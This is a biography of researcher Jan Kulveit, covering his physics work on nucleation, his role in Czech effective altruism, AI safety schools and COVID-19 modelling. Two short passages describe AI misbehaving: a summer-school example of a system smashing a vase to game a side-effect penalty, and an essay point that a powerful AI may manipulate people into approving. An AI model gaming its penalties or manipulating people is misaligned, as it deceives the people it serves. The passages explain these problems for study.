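# Jan Kulveit: a professional biography

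## Physics in Prague: how new phases begin

Jan Kulveit is a Czech researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. He leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague. He came to the subject from physics, completing a diploma in theoretical physics at the same university in 2010 and a doctorate in 2019. Between the two he took up effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) dates from the second half of 2016, and Kulveit published a history of it in March 2018. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, he was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) before he co-founded ACS. His subjects there included existential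 risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. During the COVID-19 pandemic he also co-founded Epidemic Forecasting, which modelled the spread of the disease. In January 2025 he announced *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on existential risks from the step-by-step development of AI.

As a physicist, Kulveit studied nucleation, the first step of an abrupt phase change, in which a small cluster of the new phase forms by chance and becomes large enough to keep growing. Droplets in water vapour and crystals in a cooling liquid begin this way. Pavel Demo, of the Institute of Physics of the Czech Academy of Sciences, supervised both of his theses on the subject.

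### Why new phases are slow to start

Vapour can stay vapour for a long time after liquid has become the more stable state. The classical explanation goes back to papers of the 1920s and 1930s, and Kulveit, Tichá and Demo (2015), in *Ising model simulations as a testbed for nucleation theory*, gave a short account of it. A cluster of N particles has a free energy of

ΔG(N) = −NΔμ + ησN^(2/3)

relative to the old phase. Here Δμ, taken as positive, is the free energy that each particle gives up by joining the new phase. The second term is the cost of the boundary between the phases: σ is the energy per unit of area, and η is a factor for the cluster's shape. The boundary grows only as N^(2/3) because volume is proportional to the number of particles and area to the two-thirds power of volume. In a small cluster a large share of the particles sit at the surface, so the cost wins. In a large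 one the gain wins.

The turning point is where adding one more particle changes nothing. Setting the derivative of ΔG to zero gives the critical size, and putting that size back into the formula gives the height of the barrier:

N_c = (2ησ/3Δμ)^3

ΔG_c = 4(ησ)^3/27Δμ^2

Clusters below the critical size tend to shrink, and those above it tend to grow. The table gives ΔG for two values of the surface energy ησ, with Δμ = 1 and energies in units of kT, roughly the size of an ordinary thermal fluctuation.

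| Particles in the cluster | ΔG with ησ = 6 | ΔG with ησ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 27 | 27 | 13.5 (top) |
| 64 | 32 (top) | 8 |
| 125 | 25 | −12.5 |
| 216 | 0 | −54 |

Reducing the surface energy by a quarter lowers the critical size from 64 particles to 27 and the barrier from 32 to 13.5. Cooling a vapour further below its condensation point strengthens the driving force, which also lowers the barrier. With ησ = 6 and Δμ doubled to 2, the barrier is 8.

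The barrier matters so much because the nucleation rate depends on it exponentially. This rate is the number of stable nuclei that form per unit of volume and time, and it is usually written as a prefactor times exp(−ΔG_c/kT), as in *Robustness of classical nucleation theory to chemical heterogeneity of crystal nucleating substrates* (2025). Lowering the barrier from 32 kT to 13.5 kT multiplies the exponential by e^18.5, or about a hundred million. The prefactor changes very little by comparison, and one part of it, the Zeldovich factor, rises from about 0.03 to about 0.04 in this example.

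The exponent in the formula that Kulveit and his co-authors used also contains ΔG(1), the energy of forming a cluster of one particle. This should be zero, but it is 5 or 3.5 in the table because the theory applies the surface energy of large flat surfaces to a single particle. Including the term reduces the speed-up in the example more than fourfold, to e^17, or about 24 million. This problem is one reason why people kept trying to repair the theory.

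### Lead in salt

Kulveit wrote his diploma thesis, *Nucleation of quantum dots* (2010), on crystals of common salt (NaCl) and potassium chloride (KCl) that contain traces of lead. A quantum dot is a speck of material so small that it confines electrons in every direction. Physicists wanted such dots for uses such as quantum computers, lasers and displays. A dot's properties depend heavily on its size, so a clustering process that stopped by itself at one small size would have been a convenient way to make them. Bannon and colleagues had calculated in 1980 that lead might cluster this way in some crystals of the salt family, stopping at a hexagon of three units.

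Experimenters at the Institute of Physics heated the doped crystals until the lead dissolved, then cooled them quickly and aged them. They tracked the changes by measuring the crystals' absorption of ultraviolet light. Kulveit set out to explain why the two salts behaved differently.

A lead ion carries two positive charges and replaces an ion that carries one. To stay neutral, the crystal has an empty site for each lead ion. The ion and the vacancy attract each other, and the resulting pairs are the "particles" that cluster. Kulveit computed the energies of clusters of up to four pairs, embedding each in a block of 1,229 ions and letting the lattice relax around it. He fitted his own formula for the force between lead and chlorine to the known structure of lead chloride. The number of possible arrangements rises too fast for an exhaustive search, so he mostly built larger clusters by adding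 one pair at a time to the most stable ones he had found.

In KCl the small clusters already had the structure of the Suzuki phase, an orderly pattern of lead ions and vacancies that fits the surrounding lattice. In NaCl they spread out in one plane of the crystal. Clusters in NaCl could grow past the hexagon, the supposed stopping point, because adding a fourth pair still released about 0.2 electronvolts (eV), several times the thermal energy at room temperature. Kulveit also noted that the 1980 study had left out the two-pair and four-pair arrangements that he found most stable.

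Lead in both salts should eventually form lead chloride, the stable phase. This final change would lower the energy by only about 0.1 eV per lead atom from the Suzuki phase in KCl, compared with about 0.4 eV from the flat phase in NaCl. The energy difference acts as Δμ, the driving force, in a second nucleation step, and the barrier depends on its inverse square. If the surface energies were equal, the barrier in KCl would be about sixteen times as high as in NaCl. Kulveit did not make this estimate, but he concluded that the Suzuki phase hinders the last step in KCl, which agreed with the simpler spectra that the experimenters had recorded there.

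The explanation for NaCl is less certain. Kulveit expected the flat clusters to stack into plates and turn into lead chloride at some critical thickness, but the energy differences between his stacked structures were around 0.01 eV per lead atom, too small for his method to resolve. He also wrote that only X-ray methods could determine the structure of the new phase beyond doubt. He defended *Nucleation of quantum dots* on 20 May 2010 and received the top grade.

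### A grid of spins as a test

The work on salt used nucleation theory to understand a material, but experiments are a poor way to test the theory itself. Kulveit and colleagues explained in 2015 that single nuclei are usually too small to observe, so experimenters often measure only the overall rate, which later growth obscures. Because that rate depends exponentially on quantities that nobody knows precisely, a proposed correction to the theory may improve the fit only by cancelling another error.

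This is why the Ising model is appealing. It is a grid of sites that each hold a "spin" pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and an outside field can favour one direction. If every spin points down and the field weakly favours up, the all-up state has lower energy, but a lone up spin is opposite to all its neighbours and soon flips back. The up state spreads only after chance produces a big enough island of up spins. The field drives the island's growth, while the mismatched neighbours along its edge add surface energy that opposes it. (On a two-dimensional grid, the edge of an island of N spins grows as N^(1/2), so the formulas change a little.) A simulation of a real liquid also tests the assumed forces between its atoms, whereas the Ising model needs very few such assumptions.

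The evidence in the review is mixed. Ryu and Cai had tested the theory's formula for the barrier separately from its formula for the rate, since the two rest on different assumptions. They found good agreement in the two-dimensional Ising model without adjustable parameters, but only after adding a correction to the energy of the nucleus and a surface energy that varies with temperature. Auer and Frenkel, who simulated hard spheres, found that the classical barriers were 30 to 50 per cent too low. Because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier, a theory that gives a barrier of 32 when the true value is 46 overstates the rate by a factor of about a million. Schmitz and colleagues had shown that the most common way of deciding which spins belong to a cluster fails at higher temperatures. Kulveit and his co-authors concluded that much of the earlier work needed to be re-examined.

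Simulating all this directly is wasteful. In the review's Ising example, a single nucleation event typically takes about 100,000 simulation steps to begin and then only a few to finish. Kulveit used two methods in his doctorate that avoid this problem. In umbrella sampling, the researcher adds an artificial energy term that holds the system near the rare, half-finished clusters, records how often each size occurs, and then subtracts the effect of the added term to recover the true barrier. Forward flux sampling divides the transition into stages, for instance by cluster size. The program saves the states that reach one stage, starts many short runs from them, and counts the share that reach the next stage before falling back. If there are ten stages and one run in ten succeeds at each, the whole transition has a probability of one in ten billion, yet each stage is easy to measure. *Low temperature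 nucleation rate calculations using the N-Fold way* (2024) relies mainly on the same two methods.

### Uneven surfaces and networks

One of the review's closing suggestions for further research was to simulate more realistic surfaces, whose energy varies from place to place. Kulveit took this up in his doctoral thesis, *Nucleation in complex systems*, which he defended on 26 September 2019. The thesis begins with the lead clusters in salt and moves to steadily more abstract systems.

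New phases often start on a foreign surface, such as a speck of dust or the wall of a vessel, because the surface lowers the barrier to their formation. The usual models treat that surface as uniform. Kulveit used umbrella sampling and found that an uneven surface can lower the barrier significantly even when its average energy stays the same.

The earlier numbers suggest how this can happen. Let the surface energy be 4.5 over half of an area and 7.5 over the other half, so that the average is still 6. The barriers are then 13.5 and 62.5. Almost no nuclei form in the high-energy half, but they form in the low-energy half about a hundred million times as fast as on a uniform surface, so losing half of the area makes little difference. The average is misleading because nucleation needs only one favorable spot. The arithmetic assumes patches big enough to hold a whole critical cluster. With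 finer patterns, a nucleus covers both kinds of patch, and calculating the rate requires simulation.

The last part of the doctorate moves from physical space to networks. An Ising model needs only a rule about which spins are neighbours, so it can run on any network. Researchers had already studied nucleation on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most nodes have few. *Nucleation in scale-free networks* (2010) reports that the new phase starts at poorly connected nodes and reaches the hubs later. Hanshuang Chen and colleagues (2013) varied how unequal the numbers of links were. Under a weak field, more inequality always slowed nucleation, while under a stronger one, nucleation was fastest at an intermediate level of inequality.

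Kulveit used forward flux sampling to study how a different property, the clustering coefficient, influences phase transitions in scale-free networks. The coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other. It could matter because more of the links in a tightly knit group stay inside the group, so a group that flips together may have fewer disagreeing neighbours around it, the network equivalent of a small surface.

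### Ventures outside the university

In the Foresight Institute's profile *Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit says he also co-founded an IT company, two social business projects and the Czech Wikimedia chapter, which supports Wikipedia and its sister projects in the country. He does not give dates or name the company or the two projects.

Wikimedia Česká republika became a registered association on 6 March 2008, two years before Kulveit finished his diploma. In its *Annual Report 2008*, the chapter credited its founding to a small preparatory committee without naming the committee's members. Kulveit was not on the four-person board that the chapter's members elected that May, so the evidence for his part in the founding is his own account.

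## Building effective altruism in the Czech Republic

Kulveit was still working on his doctorate when members of the Prague community around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, founded CZEA in 2016. Radim Lacina from Oxford and Aleš Flídr from Harvard's EA group also helped found it. Michal Pokorný was the first chairman, and Jan Kleňha succeeded him when Pokorný left for a job at Google in Zurich. The main source for the association's early years is Kulveit's *Introducing Czech Association for Effective Altruism*, which he posted on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 12 March 2018.

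The first project of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism was a conference, EAGxPrague 2016. Kulveit wrote that it drew over 100 participants and that membership rose from about five to about fifteen. In its strategy for 2018, the association reported 122 attendees and three founders at the start. Kulveit thought well-known foreign speakers had helped by attracting philanthropists and other busy people whom a student event would not have reached.

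Kulveit also travelled to a similar conference in Oxford. The trip would have cost more than a month's disposable income on his academic salary alone. He came back convinced that meeting the movement's core members in person was by far the best way to learn its current priorities, and CZEA shifted its focus from giving towards research.

### The comparative advantage argument

Most of the movement's advice came from people in Oxford, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One standard recommendation was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Kulveit and his colleagues asked whether that made sense in Prague.

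Their answer rests on comparative advantage, the idea that each party in a joint effort should do the work for which it gives up the least, even if another party is better at everything. If Oxford is slightly better than Prague at research and much better at raising money, Prague should still do research.

Kulveit supported this with wages. A philosophy professor in Prague might earn as little as $18,000 a year, and a mathematician with a PhD around $15,000. Suppose that the mathematician gives away a tenth of this salary, or $1,500. A programmer in California who earns $150,000 and gives the same share donates $15,000, enough to pay the mathematician for a year. If the two care about the same problems, the programmer should donate and the mathematician should do the research. (The programmer's salary is an invented figure.)

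Conferences and workshops cost much less in the Czech Republic than in Berlin or London. Prague had flights to many British airports, and much of Germany was within four to five hours by road. Kulveit thought that even an event only for people from the UK would probably be cheaper in Prague, because the airfare was less than the difference in venue costs.

The wage figures are examples, and CZEA left a proper calculation to a later project. A more serious difficulty is that low pay makes skilled people cheap to hire but also gives them a reason to leave, as Pokorný had done. In the comments under his post, Kulveit said CZEA would probably try to model the choice between staying and moving. In a 2020 appeal for donations, CZEA still cited low salaries as a reason to fund work in Prague.

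A reader asked how to adapt the movement's priorities to another country, and Kulveit replied with four steps:

1. Start from the latest conclusions of the central organisations, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell.
2. Look for local differences, and work out which of them would change the results most.
3. Think about what the place is comparatively good and bad at. People in Geneva, for example, have access to international organisations and so an advantage in policy.
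4. Imagine that the whole movement is one company, and ask which units it would open there.

He added that this may take much less work than building the original models but requires a good understanding of them, including how sensitive their results are to each input.

### The CFAR workshops

A meeting with Duncan Sabien at the Oxford conference led to talks with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US organisation that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. In spring 2017 CFAR and CZEA agreed to hold a workshop in Prague that October, with CFAR doing all the teaching and CZEA handling all the logistics. The workshop filled up quickly, so they added a second, and the two had 60 participants in total. Kulveit spent about 30 per cent of full-time hours preparing for them in the months before.

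By March 2018 Kulveit knew of at least seven workshop participants who were working directly on AI safety or moving their careers towards it or existential risk more broadly. Many others were working on building the EA movement. These are the organisers' own counts, and there is no comparison group. Some of the seven may have been working on AI safety before they came, and people who sign up for such a workshop may be unusually likely to change careers anyway. Kulveit thought it was too early to evaluate the effects.

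The workshops also brought in money. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, one of the instructors, had won a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who allocates all of it. He had put in about $5,000 and won control of about $46,000, of which he gave $25,000 to CZEA. This paid for the equivalent of one full-time employee. In his *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020), Telleen-Lawton estimated that without the donation, CZEA would have needed at least eight more months to stop relying entirely on volunteers. He based the estimate on conversations with Kulveit, so it is not independent.

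### What went wrong

The donation came too late to keep the chairman, Kleňha. He had worked about half-time for CZEA with almost no income, and in October 2017 he left for the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks policies by their costs and benefits. In *Policy prioritization in a developed country* (2018), he described his task there as raising the remaining $2 million for a study of about 70 possible Czech policies. Kulveit called failing to secure enough funding CZEA's biggest mistake as it grew.

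Kulveit thought a coordinator was worth far more to a group than the same hours of ordinary volunteering. Ten volunteers who each work a tenth of full-time hours supply one full-time equivalent, as do seven such volunteers and a coordinator who works three tenths. He judged the second group considerably more efficient because it spends less time on coordination. Ten people who all keep each other informed need 45 links, while seven who report to one coordinator need only seven.

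"Help effectively", a project to assess the impact of Czech charities, failed for a different reason, a lack of customers. CZEA did not expect local charities to be the best use of money, but planned to get people used to asking whether help works and then introduce them to less familiar subjects such as AI safety. The project went through a business incubator and had advice from a large consultancy. However, charities usually had no budget for assessments, and donors either lost interest or wanted services that CZEA did not want to provide.

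The project also had a conflict of interest. Charities hoped to hear that their work was good and needed only fine-tuning. By EA reasoning, the honest advice would usually have been to switch to something quite different, but that would have pleased no one and attracted no more customers. Kulveit concluded that the project could corrupt the reasoning of the people working on it. The project practically stopped when its leader left for the Copenhagen Consensus Center's Czech project, but it had given CZEA contacts with several large foundations and donors.

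CZEA had also planned an AI safety workshop for the summer of 2017, with speakers from both long-term safety research and mainstream machine learning. It wanted a university to host it. Some senior academics were interested but too busy with their grants and research groups, and Kulveit shifted his effort to the CFAR workshops when that opportunity came up.

### Effective Thesis

Most European students have to write a thesis, and many struggle to find a topic. Effective Thesis set out to offer them topics that mattered from an EA point of view. Kulveit expected the research to take few of the movement's resources, because students would spend the time on a thesis anyway. He also thought that the choice of topic could shape a student's whole academic career, that students would get to know possible employers, and that supervisors would learn about the subject too.

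Kulveit suggested the idea for Effective Thesis, but David Janku managed the project and did most of the work. The organisation's *Meet our team* page lists him as its founder and as its director for six years.

*Effective Thesis project review*, published by Janku and Kulveit in May 2018, covers almost a year of work, in which twelve students took up topics. Janku and Kulveit expected each student to spend 200 to 300 hours on the thesis, or 2,400 to 3,600 hours in all. The team had spent about 1,500 hours and £5,400. The review counts each student as one "trajectory change", at a cost of about £450 each. That count is generous, since nobody knew what the students would have done otherwise. The only two who had finished both wrote about AI safety and were looking for jobs in the field, but they had also had advice from other EA organisations.

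Google had given the project up to $10,000 a month in free advertising, but the ads did not bring in any students who wanted one of the topics. The busiest research organisations had little time to propose topics, so wild animal suffering was overrepresented because one organisation in that field had been especially helpful. Many of the questions were also too big for a thesis. At Kulveit's suggestion, the project turned to coaching students individually to find topics that suited their needs and opportunities.

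### A summer school and a camp

In its strategy for 2018, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) returned to the idea of an AI safety event. It argued that beginners in the field usually had to learn the basics without textbooks or teachers, and proposed a summer school to help them. The first Human-Aligned AI Summer School took place in Prague that summer.

An attendee's notes, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, cover about 15 hours of talks. One subject was how an AI system could infer what people want from what they do. This is hard because people are not perfectly rational, so the system also needs a good model of their mistakes. Victoria Krakovna spoke about unwanted side effects. If a system is penalised for any difference from what would have happened had it done nothing, it might save a vase that was about to break to earn a reward, then smash it to avoid the penalty.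 One remedy is to penalise the system only for making situations harder to reach than they would have been by default. Saving the vase then brings no penalty, but smashing it does, because no later action can restore it.

In November 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund, which uses EA donors' money to fund work on the long-term future, granted Kulveit the full $21,000 he had requested for a second school. The fund wrote in *November 2018* (2018) that the first school appeared to have gone well, a judgement based partly on what some of its members knew privately about participants.

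CZEA also helped some participants in the first AI Safety Camp, on Gran Canaria, to organise the second, which ran in Prague from 4 to 14 October 2018. The school consisted mainly of lectures by researchers, while participants in the camp did research themselves. According to *What is the AI Safety Camp?*, groups of three to five people prepared online for seven weeks and then met for ten days to produce a paper, a long blog post or a piece of software. The school and the camp shared many organisers, but Kulveit's role in the school is better documented.

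The camp was free to attend. It was to be funded by money left over from the first camp, a donation from Greg Colbourn and an application to EA Grants, a funding programme within the movement. One commenter on the announcement objected to spending EA money this way, arguing that public research funders already supported young scientists and that the organisers had no evidence that a camp would produce more than ordinary academic research. Supporters replied that public grants would take much more time to win and that the largest EA funder was too big to bother with such small projects, but they did not address the lack of evidence.

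*Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* gives 17–20 July 2024 as the dates of the summer school's fourth edition, so there were four in seven summers. The school then became annual. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* gives 22–25 July 2025 for the fifth edition, and *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* gives 13–16 July 2026 for the sixth. The 2026 programme included the training of current language models and the alignment of systems made up of people, institutions and AI.

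### Advice for other countries

Kulveit began to write about the structure of the whole movement. In *Optimal level of hierarchy for effective altruism*, Kulveit (2018) described the movement as a network and noted that many complex systems, from ecosystems to the brain, consist of dense clusters nested within larger ones. During a summer internship at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, he wrote most of a two-part guide to national associations, which he published on 17 October 2018.

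In the first part, *Why develop national-level effective altruism organizations?*, he counted full-time jobs at EA organisations and found two large centres, one around Oxford and London and the other in the Bay Area, and few medium-sized ones. He argued that smaller centres would be useful even if all the best work happened in the two largest, because they could find talented people and send them there.

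The main risk was that a new group would start with a poor understanding of EA that would be hard to correct later. But Kulveit argued that books and talks had already spread the ideas, so waiting would often leave a country with an outdated or distorted version of them. He suggested starting in smaller countries, where the movement could learn a lot and mistakes would do less damage.

The second part, *Suggestions for developing national-level effective altruism organizations*, clearly reflects CZEA's troubles. Kulveit recommended starting with about five dedicated founders, some of whom wanted to make it their job, and securing at least a year of stable funding before hiring anyone. He warned that groups that had to raise their own money drifted towards work that donors understood easily, such as charity assessment. He therefore favoured stable central funding, though he admitted that it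 could encourage groupthink. CZEA stood to gain from such a policy and later received substantial funding from CEA.

He also thought that national associations should help research projects start and then let them become independent. CZEA's strategy for 2018 already included a plan to explore founding a research institute for existential risk and AI safety, ideally with an academic partner.

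## Oxford and the COVID-19 models

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied large questions about humanity's future, above all existential risk and, in its second decade, AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. It had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. On the institute's side, Sandberg, who worked there, blames the faculty's bureaucracy, and the farewell statement, quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, mentions "increasing administrative headwinds".

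Kulveit's biographies, such as the one at MATS, describe him as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). A Czech policy study from March 2020 (Kulveit and Steiner 2020) lists him as a Senior Research Scholar, one of two grades in a programme that FHI started in 2018. FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* page describes two-year salaried contracts, with the senior grade for people who had a doctorate, or a master's degree and further research experience.

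Kulveit's exact dates as a research scholar are uncertain. The first ten scholars left in autumn 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* names eight of them but not Kulveit. That December, CNN Prima News still described him as a researcher at the institute. Scholars spent most of their time on projects they chose, which could include advising governments. This freedom probably made it easier for Kulveit to put AI alignment aside for a full year when the pandemic came.

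### A mind with several wants

Kulveit's main essay on alignment from these years, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, was online by mid-December 2018. Part of it came from a team's work at the AI Safety Camp in Prague that October.

The essay starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep the error small. It does this either by correcting the prediction or by making the person act so that the prediction comes true. Kulveit guessed that wants arise in the second way. A part of the mind tracks a quantity such as hunger or social status and "predicts" that it will be at the desired level. If it is not, the error creates a need to act. A mind contains many such parts, and their interaction determines what the person does.

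Many proposals for aligning AI assume that a person has a utility function, a single scale on which every outcome has a value. A group of agents need not have one, even if each member does. Suppose that three parts of a mind decide by majority vote how to spend the evening (the example is not Kulveit's):

- The first prefers work to friends, and friends to sleep.
- The second prefers friends to sleep, and sleep to work.
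- The third prefers sleep to work, and work to friends.

Two of the three prefer work to friends, two prefer friends to sleep, and two prefer sleep to work, so the result depends on the order in which an AI asks the questions. If it asks this person to choose between work and friends, and then between the winner and sleep, the answer is sleep. If it begins with friends and sleep, the answer is work, and if it begins with sleep and work, the answer is friends.

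"Align the AI with the human" can therefore mean different things, and Kulveit distinguished four:

1. The AI does what the person approves of, without asking questions. Only the outcome of the internal contest counts, and a powerful AI may learn to manipulate the person into approving.
2. The AI also asks questions. Its choice of questions can give some parts of the mind more power than others.
3. The AI learns the whole system, including the way the parts settle their disputes. If it then runs a more powerful version of that system, some parts may gain strength faster than others and change the outcome.
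4. The AI tries to do what the person wants it to do. It has to work out for itself what that is, there may be several consistent answers, and it is hard to establish that a system has this property at all.

Predictive processing also makes the distinction between wants and beliefs less clear. Someone who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that cause them to fail. An AI that inferred wants from actions could conclude that this person wanted to fail.

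Kulveit warned that he had no formal training in neuroscience and was more confident in the research questions than in the model of the mind behind them. He answered the objection that treating people as single agents is good enough in practice by saying that this works best in narrow domains. People trade shares for money fairly consistently, but many will exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates on different occasions.

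One commenter argued that the point about many agents did not need predictive processing. The voting example supports this, since it doesn't depend on prediction. The commenter also thought that a mind made of agents with their own utility functions would be good news, because an AI could look for a fair division between them. Someone would still have to identify the agents and decide what is fair. Kulveit's group in Prague later returned to the problem of people who are not aligned with themselves.

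### Epidemic Forecasting

Early in 2020 Kulveit expected epidemic modelling to fail decision-makers, for reasons he later gave in a retrospective, *What we tried* (2022). He thought academic modellers would advise prestigious clients such as the US and British authorities and leave most of the world without forecasts. They would use confirmed cases as input instead of estimates of actual infections. Many would also publish a single prediction, although governments need one for each of their options.

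Kulveit spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act, then started Epidemic Forecasting with colleagues from FHI and friends from CZEA. Tim Telleen-Lawton, the donor lottery winner who had supported CZEA, provided the first funding.

The project's website estimated the current number of infections in most countries and showed how it might change under responses ranging from no restrictions to strong ones. Skilled forecasters estimated the real number of infections in a few countries. The team then used simple mathematical models to extend these estimates to other countries, and fed the results into a large epidemic model. The estimated infection numbers were often ten or a hundred times the confirmed ones. The website had 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg's report.

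More governments and organisations asked for help than the team could handle. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modelling consortium of the Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. The team turned away the health ministry of another country with more than 100 million people.

The team also advised a large vaccine manufacturer on where to run trials. A vaccine trial can only end once enough participants have caught the disease. A trial that needs 150 infections takes five months at sites that produce 30 a month, but less than two at sites that produce 90. The company has to choose the sites weeks or months ahead, so it needs a forecast of the epidemic and of how people and governments will respond to it. Kulveit judged afterwards that the advice had made little difference, because many places turned out to have plenty of COVID-19.

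Confidentiality agreements cover some of this work, and Kulveit's own account is the main evidence for much of it. He estimated that he and his collaborators accounted for between a "large portion" and a "majority" of effective altruists' impact on the pandemic in its first 18 months.

### How much each measure helped

The forecasts raised the question of which restrictions worked and how well, and the team started modelling this in mid-March 2020. On 30 March a group at Imperial College London published an influential estimate of the combined effect of restrictions in 11 European countries, but had too little data to separate the effects of individual measures.

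In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effects of different interventions using data from 41 countries, mostly in Europe. *Science* published the study on 15 December 2020. Kulveit is the last of its 19 authors, a position often given to the research supervisor. The other authors include Tomáš Gavenčiak and Gavin Leech, both later his colleagues.

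The model uses the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Infections grow when R is above 1 and decline when it is below. Each measure multiplies R by a factor:

R_t = R_0 × exp(−α_1 x_1) × exp(−α_2 x_2) × …

R_0 is the reproduction number without any measures. Each x is 1 while a measure is in force and 0 otherwise, so an inactive measure leaves R unchanged. α is the measure's strength. An α of 0.48, for example, means that the measure multiplies R by 0.62, a reduction of 38 per cent.

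Nobody can observe R directly, so the team worked backwards from confirmed cases and deaths. It assumed that a case appears in the statistics about 11 days after infection on average, and a death about 22 days after. The team used these delays to estimate the number of new infections each day, and used the growth in infections to estimate R. If every infected person passed the virus on after exactly five days, an R of 3.3 would make infections grow by 27 per cent a day. The model lets this interval vary, with a mean of about five days. The team then related R to the measures in force on each day in each country.

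The data run from 22 January to 30 May 2020, or end earlier if a country lifted a measure before then. The table gives the estimates with 95 per cent intervals, which include differences between countries as well as uncertainty about the average. A negative reduction is an increase in R.

| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% interval | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% | 0.77 |
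| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% | 0.66 |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% | 0.58 |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% | 0.82 |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% | 0.73 |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% | 0.62 |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% | 0.87 |

The stricter limits on gatherings include the effect of the looser ones, and the same goes for businesses, so a calculation uses only one row of each kind. The average R_0 was 3.3. Closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to 10 people and closing high-risk businesses gives

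3.3 × 0.62 × 0.58 × 0.82 ≈ 0.97

Brauner and colleagues concluded that some countries may have been able to bring R below 1 without ordering people to stay at home, but the margin is small. If closing schools and universities reduced R by only 30 per cent, which is well within the estimate's uncertainty interval, R would be 1.10 and infections would keep growing.

Because the effects multiply, a measure lowers R by less when R is already low. In this example, closing schools and universities reduces R by 1.25 if it is introduced first and by 0.60 if it is introduced last.

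### Measures that came together

Governments often introduced several restrictions within days of each other, which makes it hard to tell which of them worked. *COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention portfolio effectiveness and risk communication predominance* argues that nobody can precisely attribute the effects of measures that occur together. *How did governmental interventions affect the spread of COVID-19 in European countries?* gives no separate estimates, partly for this reason.

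Brauner and colleagues replied that countries' responses had differed enough to tell the measures' effects apart. For the average pair of measures, they had 504 days of data, added up over all countries, on which one was in force without the other. The pair with the fewest such days, the limits on gatherings of 1,000 and 100 people, had 148. They could not separate the effects of closing schools and universities, because most countries closed both at almost the same time. Stay-at-home orders nearly always came when all the other measures were in force, so the estimate of 13 per cent covers only the order's additional effect. The Imperial group found a much larger effect for "lockdown" because it had counted several measures under that name.

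The results could still depend on how the researchers built the model. To examine this, the team had compared eight models in July 2020 in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020), which Kulveit co-authored. In one model, the effects add up instead of multiplying, so if businesses account for 35 per cent of the original transmission, closing them removes that amount whatever other measures are in force. The researchers tested the models on six countries they had held back. Models that allowed for random changes in transmission, beyond what the recorded measures explained, generalised better and gave more stable estimates.

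For the *Science* study, the team repeated its analysis under 206 conditions. Closing schools and universities reduced R by more than 35 per cent in 96 per cent of them, and limiting gatherings to 10 people did so in 99 per cent. The effect of stay-at-home orders was below 17.5 per cent in 96 per cent of the conditions. The effect of closing high-risk businesses varied more.

These percentages are not the probability that a finding is right. In 135 of the 206 conditions, the team varied its starting assumptions about quantities such as the delay between infection and death. Only five conditions tested a different model structure or used only case data or only death data. The team did report that the general pattern held within each type of test.

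*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, a paper from outside the team, reanalysed the team's data with its own model and found generally smaller effects but a very similar ranking of interventions. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the exact percentages.

Neither kind of check can rule out that people voluntarily became more careful. School closures may have worked partly by showing the public how serious the situation was. The estimates also apply only to the circumstances in which governments used each measure. Sharma and colleagues gave the example of mask mandates, which appeared in their data only alongside several other measures, so the data could not show the effect of masks alone.

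Kulveit was also one of 24 authors on *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021), a study of Europe's second wave. Seth Flaxman, first author of the Imperial study, had by then joined the team. Kulveit says the team also produced one of the first Bayesian estimates of how much winter increases transmission.

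### The dog and its master

Kulveit's biography at MATS says that he advised the World Health Organization (WHO), the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) and the Czech government. There is good evidence that he advised the Czech government. FHI lists advice to the Czech government among its scholars' work, and CNN Prima News called him a government adviser in December 2020. The biography is the only evidence that he advised the WHO and the ECDC.

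By his own account, Kulveit was one of the architects of the Czech contact-tracing system in March 2020. He later sat on the small committee that designed PES (short for "anti-epidemic system" in Czech), a risk index with five levels, each tied to a different set of restrictions.

On 3 December 2020 the government lowered the country's PES level from 4 to 3. Kulveit wrote on Facebook that the government's central management team had changed how it counted tests without consulting the modellers, which made the index fall unexpectedly. Most regions were still at level 4, and he thought the decision slightly broke even the altered rules. When the index rose again, the government returned to level 4 about ten days later than PES recommended, and by then the index had reached level 5. Kulveit wrote that the government, not PES, made the decisions.

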